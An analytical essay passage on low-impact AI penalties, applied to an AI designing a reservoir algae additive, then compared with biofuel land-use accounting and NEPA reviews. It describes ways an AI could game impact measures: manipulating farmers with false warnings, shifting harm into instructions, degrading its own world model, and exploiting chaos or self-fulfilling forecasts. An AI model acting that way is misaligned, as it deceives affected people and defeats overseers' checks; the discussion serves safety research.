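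Lindner and colleagues explain that in a chaotic world, the actual future differs greatly from the baseline whatever the agent does. The penalty therefore makes the agent do nothing, unless its engineers lower λ so far that it can also cause real damage. A more accurate simulator makes this worse because it detects more of the differences. They think the problem is tolerable if only unusual actions, such as firing weapons, set off large changes. Designed artifacts don't meet that condition, because any design that people build will disturb the air somewhere. Every design would get roughly the same large penalty, and a designer could avoid it only by producing no design.

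An AI might also take advantage of chaos by reasoning that if any action moves every atom in the atmosphere, it may as well move them to where it wants them. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Low impact* calls this "chaotic permissiveness". A commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact* feared instead that an AI would use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel out its butterfly effects and force the world back to its predicted course. A designer could similarly propose an artifact that keeps adjusting its surroundings to match the forecast.

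### Counting coarse facts and their probabilities

Armstrong and Levinstein's main remedy, which they call "twenty billion questions", has two parts. One is their long list of measurements, or coarse variables, which leave out the positions of atoms. The other is to compare how likely the outcomes are with and without the AI, instead of comparing one future with another. The close election then adds almost nothing, because Alice's chances were about even in both cases. One version of the penalty is

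$$R=\max_{w}\,\bigl|P(V_w\mid X)-P(V_w\mid \neg X)\bigr|$$

where *X* means that the AI was switched on, ¬*X* that it wasn't, and $V_w$ is the complete list of values the variables take in a possible world *w*. Lindner and colleagues consider the use of probabilities promising, and in 2021 they knew of no impact penalty that had put it into practice.

Naiff and Goel formalize the idea differently, by taking the largest difference in any one variable between the actual and baseline futures and then averaging it over random outcomes.

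Neither formula works well for an artifact. Suppose, for example, that a hundred yes-or-no facts describe the world fifty years from now, and chaos has made each one an independent coin toss. One additive disturbs the weather, as everything does, but is otherwise harmless. A second additive also disturbs the weather, but it guarantees that the fish will be gone, which is one of the hundred facts.

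| What the measure compares | Harmless additive | Additive that kills the fish |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each complete description (Armstrong and Levinstein) | 0 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Largest difference between two futures, averaged (Naiff and Goel) | 1 | 1 |
| Largest change in the probability of any one fact | 0 | 0.5 |

Armstrong and Levinstein's formula gives a tiny number because there are 2¹⁰⁰ complete descriptions, each with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Killing the fish doubles the probability of half of them and rules out the rest, so no single probability changes by more than 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The formula would detect an AI that forces the whole world into one planned outcome, which is its purpose. Armstrong and Levinstein also mention that softer versions might work. Naiff and Goel's formula gives 1 for both additives because two independent rows of a hundred coin tosses almost certainly differ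 somewhere.

The measure in the last row, a variant worked out for this example, separates the two additives, but only if the fish are on the list. Remote measurements such as the air pressure in Dhaka may reveal an AI that is taking over the world, but they would not change if an additive wiped out one species of snail in one river. However long the list is, it will miss that loss unless it includes the snail.

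The list also has to leave out whatever the task is supposed to change. *Low impact* gives the example of an AI that cures cancer and then keeps the world's yearly death statistics constant, because it was penalised for changing the death rate. For the reservoir, the list would have to leave out how clear the water is and how much additive it contains.

Another approach is to compare the average value of the futures. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* defines its baseline as the expected value of a world without the agent. This average covers the builders' uncertainty about the state of the world, how it works and what they themselves want, so changes in the weather that are as likely to help people as to hurt them cancel out. The paper also distinguishes a broken vase from a catastrophe by placing the result on a scale that runs from this baseline down to the value of a world unrelated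 to anything people prefer.

Averaging over possible outcomes can hide an artifact's impact. If an additive has an even chance of doubling the number of fish or killing them all, the expected number of fish doesn't change, and an AI that values each fish equally would find no impact. Comparing the probability that any fish survive with and without the additive would reveal the impact.

Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest measuring impact by how hard it is to detect. If no record remains of some inhabitant of nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact. They imagine an ideal reasoner trying to work out whether the AI was switched on. The reasoner receives random pieces of evidence about a later moment until the evidence favours one answer by more than ten to one. The more evidence the reasoner needs, the lower the impact.

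This fits artifacts badly because being easy to trace isn't a harm. Inspectors might want a harmless dye in the additive so they could follow it downstream, but the measure would favour leaving the dye out. Killing a snail that nobody had recorded could leave hardly any evidence, so the measure might barely penalise it.

### A thousand copies

If each artifact may score up to 0.01, one that scores 0.001 passes. A thousand copies also pass if each is scored separately, but if their effects add up, the total is 1, a hundred times the limit for one artifact.

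Effects don't always add up so simply. If 0.001 is instead each copy's independent chance of releasing something that nobody can get rid of, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of the thousand copies does so. If the harm grows with the square of the concentration, a thousand copies can total 1 even though each would score only one in a million on its own. Tests on a single reservoir would be unlikely to detect an effect that small.

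Armstrong and Levinstein proposed making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and what they produce, so that several low-impact AIs would not have a large combined impact. That might prevent AIs from working together, but copies of an additive can build up in a river without any cooperation.

Even with a perfect forecast, an impact penalty can miss the total effect of an artifact's copies if the baseline removes only one copy at a time. Suppose 500 treated reservoirs are enough to kill all the fish in the river they drain into, and 1,000 towns treat theirs. If any one town had not treated its reservoir, the fish would still have died, so every copy scores zero. The baseline therefore has to remove all the copies at once, so the score belongs to the design rather than to a single artifact.

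The designer then needs a forecast of how many copies people will make. If ten towns will probably use the additive but there is a 1 per cent chance that 100,000 will, the expected number is about 1,010. Nearly all of that comes from the unlikely case, so a forecast based on the most likely number would be about a hundred times too low.

Copies also share their faults. Suppose a species of fish lives in only two lakes, and each population has a 10 per cent chance of dying out. If the causes are unrelated, the species has a 1 per cent chance of disappearing. If the danger in both lakes is the same flaw in the same recipe, the chance is 10 per cent. Each lake's odds are the same in both cases, so a measure calculated one fact at a time gives the same result for both unless "the species survives somewhere" is one of the facts.

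### What the model leaves out

All of these scores come from a predictive model, so a penalty can't include an effect that the model doesn't contain. If the model doesn't link the additive to the snails, the penalty for the additive's effect on them is zero, whatever the discount factor or list of variables. The gridworld experiments could rely on a perfect simulator, but Naiff and Goel point out that no agent has one for the real world, and they found little research on what this means for low-impact AI.

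Longer forecasts help only while the model remains accurate. *MAGIC* (2026) trains teams of game-playing agents using rollouts, or simulated future steps, from a learned model. Without added delay between actions and rewards, the agents did best with three-step rollouts, winning 83.4 per cent of games. With a six-step delay, they did best with eight-step rollouts. With a twelve-step delay, they won 18.2 per cent of games with one-step rollouts, 39.5 per cent with eight steps and 31.2 per cent with ten. By ten steps, the model's prediction error had grown from 0.020 to 0.450. The researchers could find the best length by playing many games, but nobody can rerun thirty years of a reservoir to find out where the forecast stopped being useful.

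Searching for a low penalty makes gaps in an AI's model more dangerous. Suppose the AI considers 1,000 recipes, of which only 5 are harmless, and its model overlooks the harm in 1 per cent of the others. About 15 recipes will appear harmless, but about 10 of them, or two-thirds, will be harmful.

The AI may also be able to lower its penalty by knowing less. Naiff and Goel warn that an agent has an incentive to change its own world model so that its actions appear to have little impact. A designer that decides which tests to run could achieve the same thing by not testing the additive on fish. Somebody else could supply the world model, but an AI that can predict more than that model does can plan effects that the model treats as chance.

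The model may also improve later. An agent's next penalty would reflect the improvement, but a design people already use was scored with the old model.

Measures that compare probabilities tend to give lower penalties to effects that are poorly understood. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if an AI can't predict an outcome precisely, the outcome's probability is likely to be similar with and without the AI. They regard this as helpful, since it separates small accidental impacts from large deliberate ones. For an artifact, it can be a serious fault, because a model with no information about how an additive affects fish may give them the same chance of survival with or without the additive. The least understood additive then gets the lowest penalty.

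Wide uncertainty about an artifact should therefore raise its score. One way is to calculate the penalty separately under every model that fits the evidence and use a high value instead of the average. Suppose nine models give an additive a penalty of 0.05 and a tenth gives it 0.8. The average is 0.125, so the additive would pass a limit of 0.2, although it would fail if the tenth model's value were used. Using a high value also gives the AI a reason to run the fish test, because ruling out the tenth model would lower the penalty.

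The rule can't use the worst model anyone can think of, since some model will predict disaster for almost any new substance. In the discussion of *Low impact*, one participant expects any check strict enough to catch the disasters to raise a huge number of false alarms, because the AI won't have the knowledge to tell which alarms are false. Naiff and Goel suggest a narrower rule, under which an AI avoids high-impact actions whose value is low or very uncertain. This would allow an uncertain design whose possible effects are all small.

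Uncertainty should also count for more when people can't act on what they learn. Suppose an additive has a one-in-ten chance of doing 1 unit of harm a year, and the harm becomes obvious after two years. The town would then stop buying the short-lived version, so its expected harm is 0.2 units. The self-renewing version would continue, so its expected harm over fifty years is 5 units. But if the harm took forty years to become obvious, the town would keep buying the short-lived version until then, and its expected harm would be 4 units, nearly as much as the self-renewing version's.

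## How should effects that pass through people's choices be counted?

An inaction rollout can leave an AI agent idle, but the people who use an artifact and live with it have no do-nothing action. If a simulation left everyone around the reservoir idle, nobody would mix the additive or pour it in, and every design would get a penalty of zero. Whoever runs the rollout must therefore make assumptions about what people do. In an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021), Alexander Turner said that people's possible actions are hard to quantify, and agreed that this is a big part of why AUP measures the robot's abilities and not its owner's.

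The assumption matters most for human-mediated effects, which occur only because people choose to do something with an artifact or in response to it.

### Thirty per cent less algae or five per cent more

Suppose the AI designs a weaker additive, which cuts the algae that grow on each unit of fertiliser runoff by 30 per cent. Until now the town has limited how much fertiliser the farmers upstream may spread. Once the additive is in use, the town lifts the limit, and the farmers raise their runoff by 50 per cent. If algae grow in proportion to runoff, their new level as a multiple of the old one is

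$$0.7\times1.5=1.05$$

The table compares four assumptions about the farmers, with the old levels of runoff and algae set at 100. The worst case assumes they could plausibly double their runoff.

| Assumption | Runoff | Algae | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| They behave as before | 100 | 70 | −30% |
| They respond as predicted | 150 | 105 | +5% |
| They do the worst they plausibly could | 200 | 140 | +40% |
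| Their choices are theirs and don't count | left out | 70 | −30% |

Assuming that people behave as before takes little forecasting, since last year's runoff is on record. But the assumption is still a prediction, and in this case it is wrong. It also needs an exception for pouring the additive into the reservoir, which is itself new behaviour. Somebody has to decide that this is part of the task and that lifting the fertiliser limit isn't.

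Predicting how farmers will respond gives the right penalty if the prediction is right. The additive reduces algae only if runoff rises by less than 43 per cent. A forecaster who expected a 40 per cent rise would report 2 per cent less algae, and one who expected 50 per cent would report 5 per cent more. A modest disagreement about farmers' behaviour can therefore change whether the additive is judged helpful or harmful.

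Assuming the worst makes sense for an artifact whose misuse nobody could reverse, but the result then depends mostly on what counts as plausible. The worst case should also be worked out for the baseline. The table's +40 per cent depends on the limit holding without the additive. If the farmers could just as plausibly have ignored the limit and doubled their runoff anyway, the worst case would be 200 without the additive and 140 with it, which is again a change of −30 per cent.

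Leaving people's choices out gives the same −30 per cent as assuming that the farmers behave as before, but it rests on the view that their response is their own responsibility. No measurement could refute that view, whereas a summer of measurements could refute the assumption by showing that the farmers did respond.

### Separating the farmers' part from the additive's

Leaving out the farmers' choices means separating their effect from the additive's, but the two effects measured alone don't add up to the actual change. The additive alone removes 30 units of algae and the farmers alone add 50, which would be a net increase of 20. The actual increase is 5, because the additive also works on the extra runoff.

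Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, prove a formula that does give the total effect. It takes the effect that passes only through people's later actions and subtracts the change that would result from removing the physical effect while keeping those actions the same. In the reservoir example, the farmers' response without the additive would add 50 to the algae. Removing the additive while the farmers keep their new habits would raise the algae from 105 to 150, a change of 45. The total effect is therefore 50 − 45 = 5.

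They apply the formula to a simulated patient with sepsis whom a clinician and an AI treat together without success. A different choice at one step would have given the patient an estimated 82 per cent chance of recovery. About 46 per cent of that choice's effect comes from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and the rest from the patient's condition. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023) warn in an earlier paper, *Agent-Specific Effects*, that one treatment can look better than another only because it prompts a different response from the clinician.

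The formula doesn't determine how much credit the additive deserves. Its own effect is −30 if the farmers behave as before and −45 if they behave as they really do. If credit is based on the second figure, the designer gets more of it as the farmers pollute more, and would get 60 if they doubled their runoff, so the designer would benefit from careless farmers.

### When are later choices "on us"?

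In at least one case, Turner has defended leaving out the effects of people's later choices. In a discussion of the AXRP interview, a reader asked whether the idea of low impact breaks down if people use what they learn from a low-impact AI to build a high-impact one. Turner replied that this seems "on us", because by the end of the experiments the low-impact AI hasn't changed what people can achieve. He added that he was describing a way to understand impact, not how an AI would implement it.

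There is a case for extending this view to artifacts. If an AI is penalised for everything people do with its work, its best option may be to withhold the work. People may also have good reasons for their choices. The town could have kept its fertiliser limit and had clearer water, but it used the additive to get larger harvests instead. A penalty for the 5 per cent increase in algae would leave out the value of those harvests.

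But Turner's reason applies only while people's options stay the same, and designs usually exist to change them. It may fail even when the options don't change. A reader pointed out that one can judge people's prospects by everything they might do or by what they will predictably do. The town was always free to lift the limit, so the additive changed nothing there by the first standard, but it changed a great deal by the second. If the designer's own model predicts that change with near certainty, leaving it out seems arbitrary.

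The people harmed by a choice are often not the people who made it, either. The town and the farmers chose to have more fertiliser, and the anglers got more algae as a result. "It was your choice" is a good answer to a farmer who complains about the water, but not to an angler, who didn't make that choice.

A designer could also exploit a rule that never counts effects that pass through people's choices. An additive might be harmless to fish but come with instructions to drain the reservoir every autumn. If the staff follow the instructions, the fish die, but the design gets no penalty. An AI that optimised under this rule would have a reason to move harm out of the chemistry and into the instructions. Default settings raise a milder version of the problem. If a dosing pump leaves the factory set to twice the necessary dose and most operators never change the setting, the overdose is formally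 their choice, so the rule would not count it against the design.

In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, suggested a related way to divide up effects. He gave the example of an agent that leaves a house, after which wind blows in through the open door and breaks a vase. He suggested that the agent should undo what the wind does but not what people do. Turner expected this distinction to get messy and to be open to exploitation in edge cases. Such cases are easy to find among artifacts. If a farm's spreader sets its own rate from satellite images, it is unclear whether the extra fertiliser counts as the farmer's choice or as something more like the wind. *SafeLife 1.0* set the question aside on the grounds that a full account of an agent's effects needs a theory of moral responsibility that covers its interactions with other agents.

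A compromise would exclude the effects of people's choices from the penalty only when those people understand the effects and bear the harm themselves. This would exclude colds caught by swimmers in the newly clear water, but not the drained reservoir or the anglers' algae. Somebody would still have to judge how well people understood what they were doing.

### Taking away the reason to manipulate

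An AI that gains from people's behaviour may also have a reason to manipulate it. Turner told AXRP that AUP helps prevent manipulation only to the extent that it stops an agent from seeking power, including by manipulating people. An AI designer that has stopped acting gains no power anyway, so AUP does little to discourage it from misleading people.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a method aimed at such incentives. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what it should be like and if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. Their examples include people's political beliefs. For the reservoir, the delicate part is what the farmers do:

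```
          +--> additive in the water --+
          |                            |
design ---+                            +--> algae --> task score
          |                            |
          +--> farmers' runoff --------+
```

Arrows stand for causes. An AI can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to its score. The lower path therefore gives the designer a reason to influence the farmers, for example with a label that exaggerates the danger of fertiliser. Farquhar and colleagues cut the arrow from the design to the farmers when they calculate the score:

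$$\text{task score}(a)=U(a,\,Z_{\bar a})$$

Here *U* is the value of the outcome, *a* is the design, *ā* is a default action such as issuing no design, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is what the farmers would have done after the default. The weaker additive is then credited with a 30 per cent cut regardless of its label. The farmers may still respond to the label, but their response no longer affects the score.

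To estimate $Z_{\bar a}$, Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating what would follow from a trusted default policy. If that is impossible, one can use a rule for how the delicate part usually changes, or assume it keeps its present value. For the farmers, the three estimates would be a forecast without the additive, the recent trend in runoff, and last year's figure. An ordinary experiment usually can't measure $Z_{\bar a}$, because nobody can observe the same farmers both responding and not responding.

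In the first test by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent has to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them. An agent whose score treats the person as still standing on the path takes the long way, because pushing would earn it nothing. This agent has no incentive to use the person as a means, but it will still take advantage of what has already happened to them. When the researchers made it act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes knocked the person in by accident and then took the short way.

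Their second test used simulated recommendation systems that earned a point for every click, with simulated users who grew more interested in whatever topics they saw. With an ordinary objective, the systems gradually favoured predictable users and made their tastes even more predictable. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) applied the method to two small games by cutting the path from one player's decision to the other's, so that the first could gain nothing by deceiving the second.

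Farquhar and colleagues say that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the system's unintended effects on the delicate part are unlikely to be bad, a property they call stability. The farmers lack this stability, since they raise their runoff by 50 per cent even though the designer gains nothing from it, and the algae still increase by 5 per cent.

### Answers that nobody reads

A related idea concerns oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle that earns rewards for accuracy may prefer answers that make themselves come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a counterfactual oracle, which can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. On a few randomly chosen occasions, the answer stays hidden from everyone, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores it. On all other occasions people read the answer, and the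 oracle earns nothing. In symbols, the reward is

$$I_E\cdot S(F,o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, *F* is the true outcome, *o* is the answer, and *S* is a score that is highest on average when the oracle reports its honest expectation. The best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody read the prediction.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network as an oracle to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Its error fell to zero on unread answers but not on published ones, because investors and customers reacted to them. In their example, a company that would earn 6 without a prediction earns 7.8 after the oracle publicly predicts 6. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) diagrams the world where the answer is read beside the world where it is unread, and shows that the oracle has no incentive to influence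 the actual world. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) instead erases the answer within the AI's planning model.

A designer needs one further step, because nobody will use a hidden recipe to clear the water. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment in the cases where the answer stays hidden. For the additive, an automated laboratory could make the hidden recipe and test it in a sealed tank of reservoir water. The designer's score would then come from a tank that no farmers use, which removes people from the task score much as Farquhar and colleagues' method does. The town would also have to avoid asking a second AI for a recipe whenever the first recipe stayed hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against repeating a question in this way, because the first system could then anticipate a world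 in which people read the second answer.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a prediction for a world in which nobody reads it is about the wrong world for anyone who does. The town wants to know how much algae it will have after it has seen the recipe and the forecast. But more than one forecast may remain true after publication. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks about her start-up's chances when investors will also read the answer. If either 10 per cent or 90 per cent would become correct once announced, an AI that chose between them would be deciding the company's future.

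The same could happen with a forecast of how many towns will adopt an additive. If "few" and "many" would each come true once announced, an AI that minimises its penalty has a reason to announce "few". Heitzig proposes reporting a range set by a fixed rule, so that the AI has nothing to choose. In the simple cases he analyses, the range runs from the outcome with no information to the outcome that would come true if it were forecast. For Armstrong and O'Rourke's company, it would presumably run from 6 to 10.5, because a public prediction of 10.5 would come true. Whoever sets the penalty could then use the more harmful end of the range.

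### The incentive returns through the penalty

Since the path-specific score prevents manipulation but misses the farmers' response, one could leave people out of the task score and count them in the penalty:

$$\text{total}=U(a,\,Z_{\bar a})-\lambda\,H(a,\,Z_a)$$

*H* is the harm, calculated from $Z_a$, which is what people are predicted to do with the design in the world. The combination is untested, and it is flawed by Farquhar and colleagues' own rule because a path now runs from the design through the farmers to the penalty. The designer therefore has a reason to influence the farmers again.

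The next table shows the combined score for four versions of the weaker additive. The task score is the percentage by which the additive reduces algae when it is used and runoff is at 100. The harm is any rise in algae above their old level.

| Version | Predicted runoff | Predicted algae | Task score | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 150 | 105 | 30 | 5 |
| With a false warning that fertiliser turns it poisonous | 100 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
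| With an accurate runoff gauge for every farm | 100 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| With a smell so bad that nobody uses it | 100 | 100 | 30 | 0 |

For any λ above zero, the plain version scores lower than the other three, which tie. The formula counts only the resulting runoff, so it doesn't distinguish the false warning, which deceives farmers, from the gauge, which informs them. The foul-smelling version gets full credit in one term for what it would do in use, and avoids the penalty in the other because nobody will use it. Calculating both terms with the same forecast of how many people will use the additive would fix this mismatch, but it would also give the designer a reason to oversell its product.

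Steering people can improve a measured outcome. In *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025), a simulated system recommends routes to users who learn from experience, and they reach a better result than they would by themselves. The paper suggests that this is partly because the system slows the users' natural drift towards a worse outcome, but it also acknowledges a more troubling explanation, that the system may succeed by confusing them.

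One way to remove the incentive is to fix the predicted response in advance. Somebody other than the designer could estimate that farmers raise their runoff by 50 per cent after any additive of this strength, and use that figure whatever is on the label. Every version would then have a harm of 5, so the designer would gain nothing from the false warning. But the designer would gain nothing from the honest gauge either, and an additive that provoked an unusually bad response would get only the average penalty. This trade-off seems unavoidable, because a penalty that takes account of how a particular design changes people's behaviour also rewards the designer for changing it.

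Assuming the worst about users changes the designer's incentive but doesn't remove it. The designer has no reason to write a frightening label, because a label doesn't change the worst that the farmers could do. A valve that shuts off each farm's drains does change it, so the designer is better off restricting people than persuading them. A measure of what people can still reach would have to count that restriction as a loss.

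Another approach is to penalise influence itself. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes one limit on how far a system may shift a person's preferences in total and another on each single step. But the farmers may have wanted to spread more fertiliser all along, so their preferences need not change when they do. A limit on changes in behaviour would cover their response, but it would also count against the gauge. *Constructive Alignment* lets the baseline depend on the setting, so that in education the comparison might be with a human tutor. For an additive, the equivalent would be the label an ordinary engineer would have written. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), most earlier work tries to remove every incentive to influence people, while some researchers train systems to influence people for the better where it is clear what "better"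 means. The farmers and the anglers would probably disagree about what it means for fertiliser.

The water company could also give the AI fewer ways to influence people. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second proposal is an oracle that can only choose from a short list of answers that people already consider safe. Similarly, the company could accept only a formula and a dose from the AI and have its own staff write the label. This would prevent the false warning but not the smell.

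Perhaps the most promising option is to use the forecast of harm as a check that the designer never learns from. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking an AI for a prediction as if its answer would have no influence, then having a second copy, which can't alter the prediction, judge whether showing it to people would do harm. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop this into a system whose training never depends on the consequences of releasing its answers. A separate check compares the predicted odds of harm with and without releasing an answer, and withholds the answer if the difference is too large. Their safety argument doesn't cover people who deliberately put an honest predictor to harmful use.

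Such a check on designs could include the farmers' response without teaching the AI to manage it. If the check allowed no increase in algae, the plain additive would fail and the company would presumably ask for another design. If one design in a hundred happened to carry a label that frightened the farmers, and only those designs passed, the company would get such a design after about a hundred requests on average, even though the AI never tried to frighten anybody.

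## What happened when regulators counted effects that pass through other people's choices?

Regulators have dealt with a real version of the fertiliser problem. Making ethanol from American corn raises the price of corn, and a Brazilian farmer may respond by clearing forest to grow more. Officials had to decide whether to count that clearing against the fuel. The US Supreme Court decided a similar question, whether an agency that approves a railway must study the oil drilling that the railway would make possible. Both cases required comparing a world with the fuel or railway to a world without it, and then choosing which differences mattered.

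### From a corn field to a cleared forest

Until 2008, most studies compared ethanol with gasoline by adding up the greenhouse gases from producing the raw material, refining it and burning the fuel. On those stages alone, corn ethanol emits the equivalent of 135 grams of carbon dioxide per megajoule of energy, against 92 for gasoline. The studies then subtracted the roughly 62 grams that corn takes out of the air as it grows, which left ethanol at 74 grams, 20 per cent less than gasoline.

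Searchinger and colleagues (2008), in *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases*, objected that this credits the fuel with the carbon the land absorbs but ignores what the land would have done otherwise. Most of the corn would have fed livestock. When a distillery buys it, feed becomes scarcer, prices rise, and farmers around the world plough up forest and grassland to grow the missing grain. This conversion, called indirect land-use change, releases carbon stored in the plants and soil.

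The baseline was a forecast for 2016, which was compared with a forecast for the same year with 56 billion more litres of corn ethanol. A model of world agriculture represented farmers by elasticities, which measure how much supply and demand respond to prices. In the model, the extra ethanol used the corn from 12.8 million hectares, and the price of corn rose by 40 per cent. A by-product of ethanol replaced about a third of the lost animal feed, and people bought slightly less meat and milk. But farmers outside the United States generally need more land to grow a tonne of grain, so the model predicted 10.8 million hectares of new cropland, including 2.8 million in Brazil.

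Each converted hectare released 351 tonnes on average. A litre of ethanol holds about 21.5 megajoules, so spreading the emissions over 30 years of fuel gives

$$\frac{10.8\ \text{million ha}\times 351\ \text{tonnes}}{56\ \text{billion litres}\times 21.5\ \text{MJ}\times 30}\approx 105\ \text{grams per MJ}$$

The published figure is 104 grams, which brings ethanol's total to 177 grams, 93 per cent above gasoline. Ethanol had shown a modest saving over gasoline before the model included farmers who don't sell to distilleries.

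The result also depends heavily on the choice of 30 years. Spreading the same emissions over 100 years would cut the land-use figure to about 31 grams and put ethanol only 14 per cent above gasoline. Searchinger and colleagues chose 30 years partly because people usually saw ethanol as a temporary fuel until better technology arrived. They calculated that ethanol would take 167 years to offset the carbon released by the clearing.

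They also assumed that ethanol's effects on yields cancel out, because higher prices allow farmers to use more irrigation and fertiliser, which raises yields, but also lead them to plant poorer land, which lowers average yields. In a more favourable scenario, better yields supplied a fifth of the replacement grain, each converted hectare released half as much carbon, and ethanol cut emissions by 40 per cent before counting land-use change. The payback time fell to 34 years, so ethanol still raised emissions slightly over 30 years.

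The drop in meat and milk consumption shows a danger of penalties that track a single quantity. About half of the drop came from poorer diets in developing countries. When people eat less, farmers clear less land, so ethanol's emissions score improves. An artifact penalty that counted only carbon would likewise be lower if the artifact left people hungry.

Searchinger and colleagues point out that a ban on growing fuel crops on newly cleared land wouldn't solve the problem either, because distilleries would buy corn from existing fields and other farmers would clear land to replace that corn.

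### Five estimates of one effect

Meanwhile the US government was requiring fuel companies to use more ethanol under the Renewable Fuel Standard, which Congress created in 2005 and greatly expanded in 2007. To qualify, conventional biofuels have to emit at least 20 per cent less than gasoline. *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard* (Lark, Hendricks and colleagues, 2022) compares several official estimates. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had included land-use change and projected that corn ethanol would emit 73.2 grams in 2022, 21.4 per cent less than gasoline's 93.1. That was 1.3 grams below the 74.5 grams allowed under the 20 per cent rule.

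California's Low Carbon Fuel Standard also counted land-use change, adding 19.8 grams to corn ethanol's score for 2019. This put the fuel's score 24 per cent below gasoline's, compared with 45 per cent below without the addition. Like any response fixed in advance, this standard figure doesn't reward a distillery for making land clearing less likely.

The lowest estimate for land-use change, 7.4 grams, came from the default values for 2020 in GREET, Argonne National Laboratory's model of fuel emissions. The 2008 paper had taken its 20 per cent saving from the same model.

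Lark and colleagues studied 2008 to 2016 in retrospect. They compared observed prices and land use with a baseline in which the law still required only the ethanol volumes of 2005, so they had to estimate only the baseline, not both scenarios. They used a statistical model and past records to estimate how prices changed the chance that a farmer would plant corn or turn pasture into cropland, with separate estimates for different regions.

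"Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard" found that the expanded standard had raised corn prices by about 31 per cent and added 2.1 million hectares of US cropland. The resulting emissions in the United States alone, including nitrous oxide from extra fertiliser, were 38.7 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule of ethanol.

| Estimate | World or worlds behind the number | Land-use emissions (grams per MJ) | Ethanol compared with gasoline |
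|---|---|---|---|
| Searchinger and colleagues | Forecast 2016, with and without 56 billion extra litres | 104 worldwide | +93% |
| EPA | Projection for 2022 | −3.8 in the US, +30.1 abroad | −21% |
| California | Approved values for 2019 | 19.8 in total | −24% |
| GREET | Default values for 2020 | 2.0 in the US, 5.4 abroad | −42% |
| Lark and colleagues | Observed 2008–2016, against the 2005 mandate only | 38.7 in the US | +24%, using EPA's other figures |

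All five estimates show that land-use change adds to ethanol's emissions overall, but the largest total is 14 times the smallest. They also differ on where land is cleared. EPA projected a small fall in emissions from US land, while Lark and colleagues found a rise larger than EPA's entire estimate for foreign land. Searchinger and colleagues' model implies about 39,000 hectares of new US cropland for each extra billion litres, while Lark and colleagues' 2022 results imply about 101,000. Searchinger and colleagues' estimate of carbon per hectare is higher, however, at 351 tonnes worldwide compared with Lark and colleagues' 181 or so for US land. Two estimates can therefore be fairly close in total while differing at most steps in the causal chain.

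The first link, the rise in corn prices, is especially uncertain. The estimate is 31 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 70 per cent. Lark and colleagues did not carry that uncertainty through to their later results, so their intervals for land and emissions are too narrow to describe the whole chain.

Both studies drew quick replies. Wang and Haq (2008), in *Letter to Science*, called Searchinger and colleagues' discussion timely but noted that analysts had been examining land-use change since the 1990s. On the day Lark and colleagues' paper appeared, the Renewable Fuels Association, which represents the ethanol industry, published *Preliminary Rebuttal to PNAS Report* (2022), accusing them of combining worst-case assumptions with cherry-picked data. It also pointed to funding from the National Wildlife Federation, though the paper also lists grants from the Department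 of Energy and the National Science Foundation. Hill, in *The sobering truth about corn ethanol*, accepted Lark and colleagues' conclusion that ethanol produced under the mandate emits no less than gasoline and probably more.

The USDA's *Review of Recent PNAS Publication on GHG Impacts of Corn Ethanol* (2022) describes how Lark and colleagues put their own estimate for US land into EPA's older total, which moved ethanol from 21.4 per cent below gasoline to 24.3 per cent above. The sum may count some clearing twice, because the more land American farmers plough, the less grain farmers abroad have to replace. Lark and colleagues say a full reanalysis would be better than this partial revision. But even without any of EPA's foreign emissions, ethanol comes to 85.6 grams, only 8 per cent below gasoline, and still fails the 20 per cent condition.

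The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending law that Congress passed in July 2025, excludes indirect land-use change from the emissions calculation for another programme, the clean-fuel production credit, starting in 2026. Fuels with lower calculated emissions earn a larger credit. The exclusion in effect sets emissions from indirect land-use change at zero, which is lower than every total in the table.

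### A railway and the oil it would carry

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before taking them. Reviewers compare a proposal with a no-action alternative, which is what would happen if the agency didn't go ahead. This is the legal counterpart of an inaction baseline, but the law doesn't treat inaction as harmless. The current text, quoted in *The U.S. Supreme Court Tames the NEPA Beast* (Wedeking, 2025), requires an agency to analyse any negative environmental impacts of not acting and to consider a reasonable range of alternatives. A review of the self-renewing additive under these rules would have to describe the damage done by untreated algae and would probably have to consider the short-lived version too.

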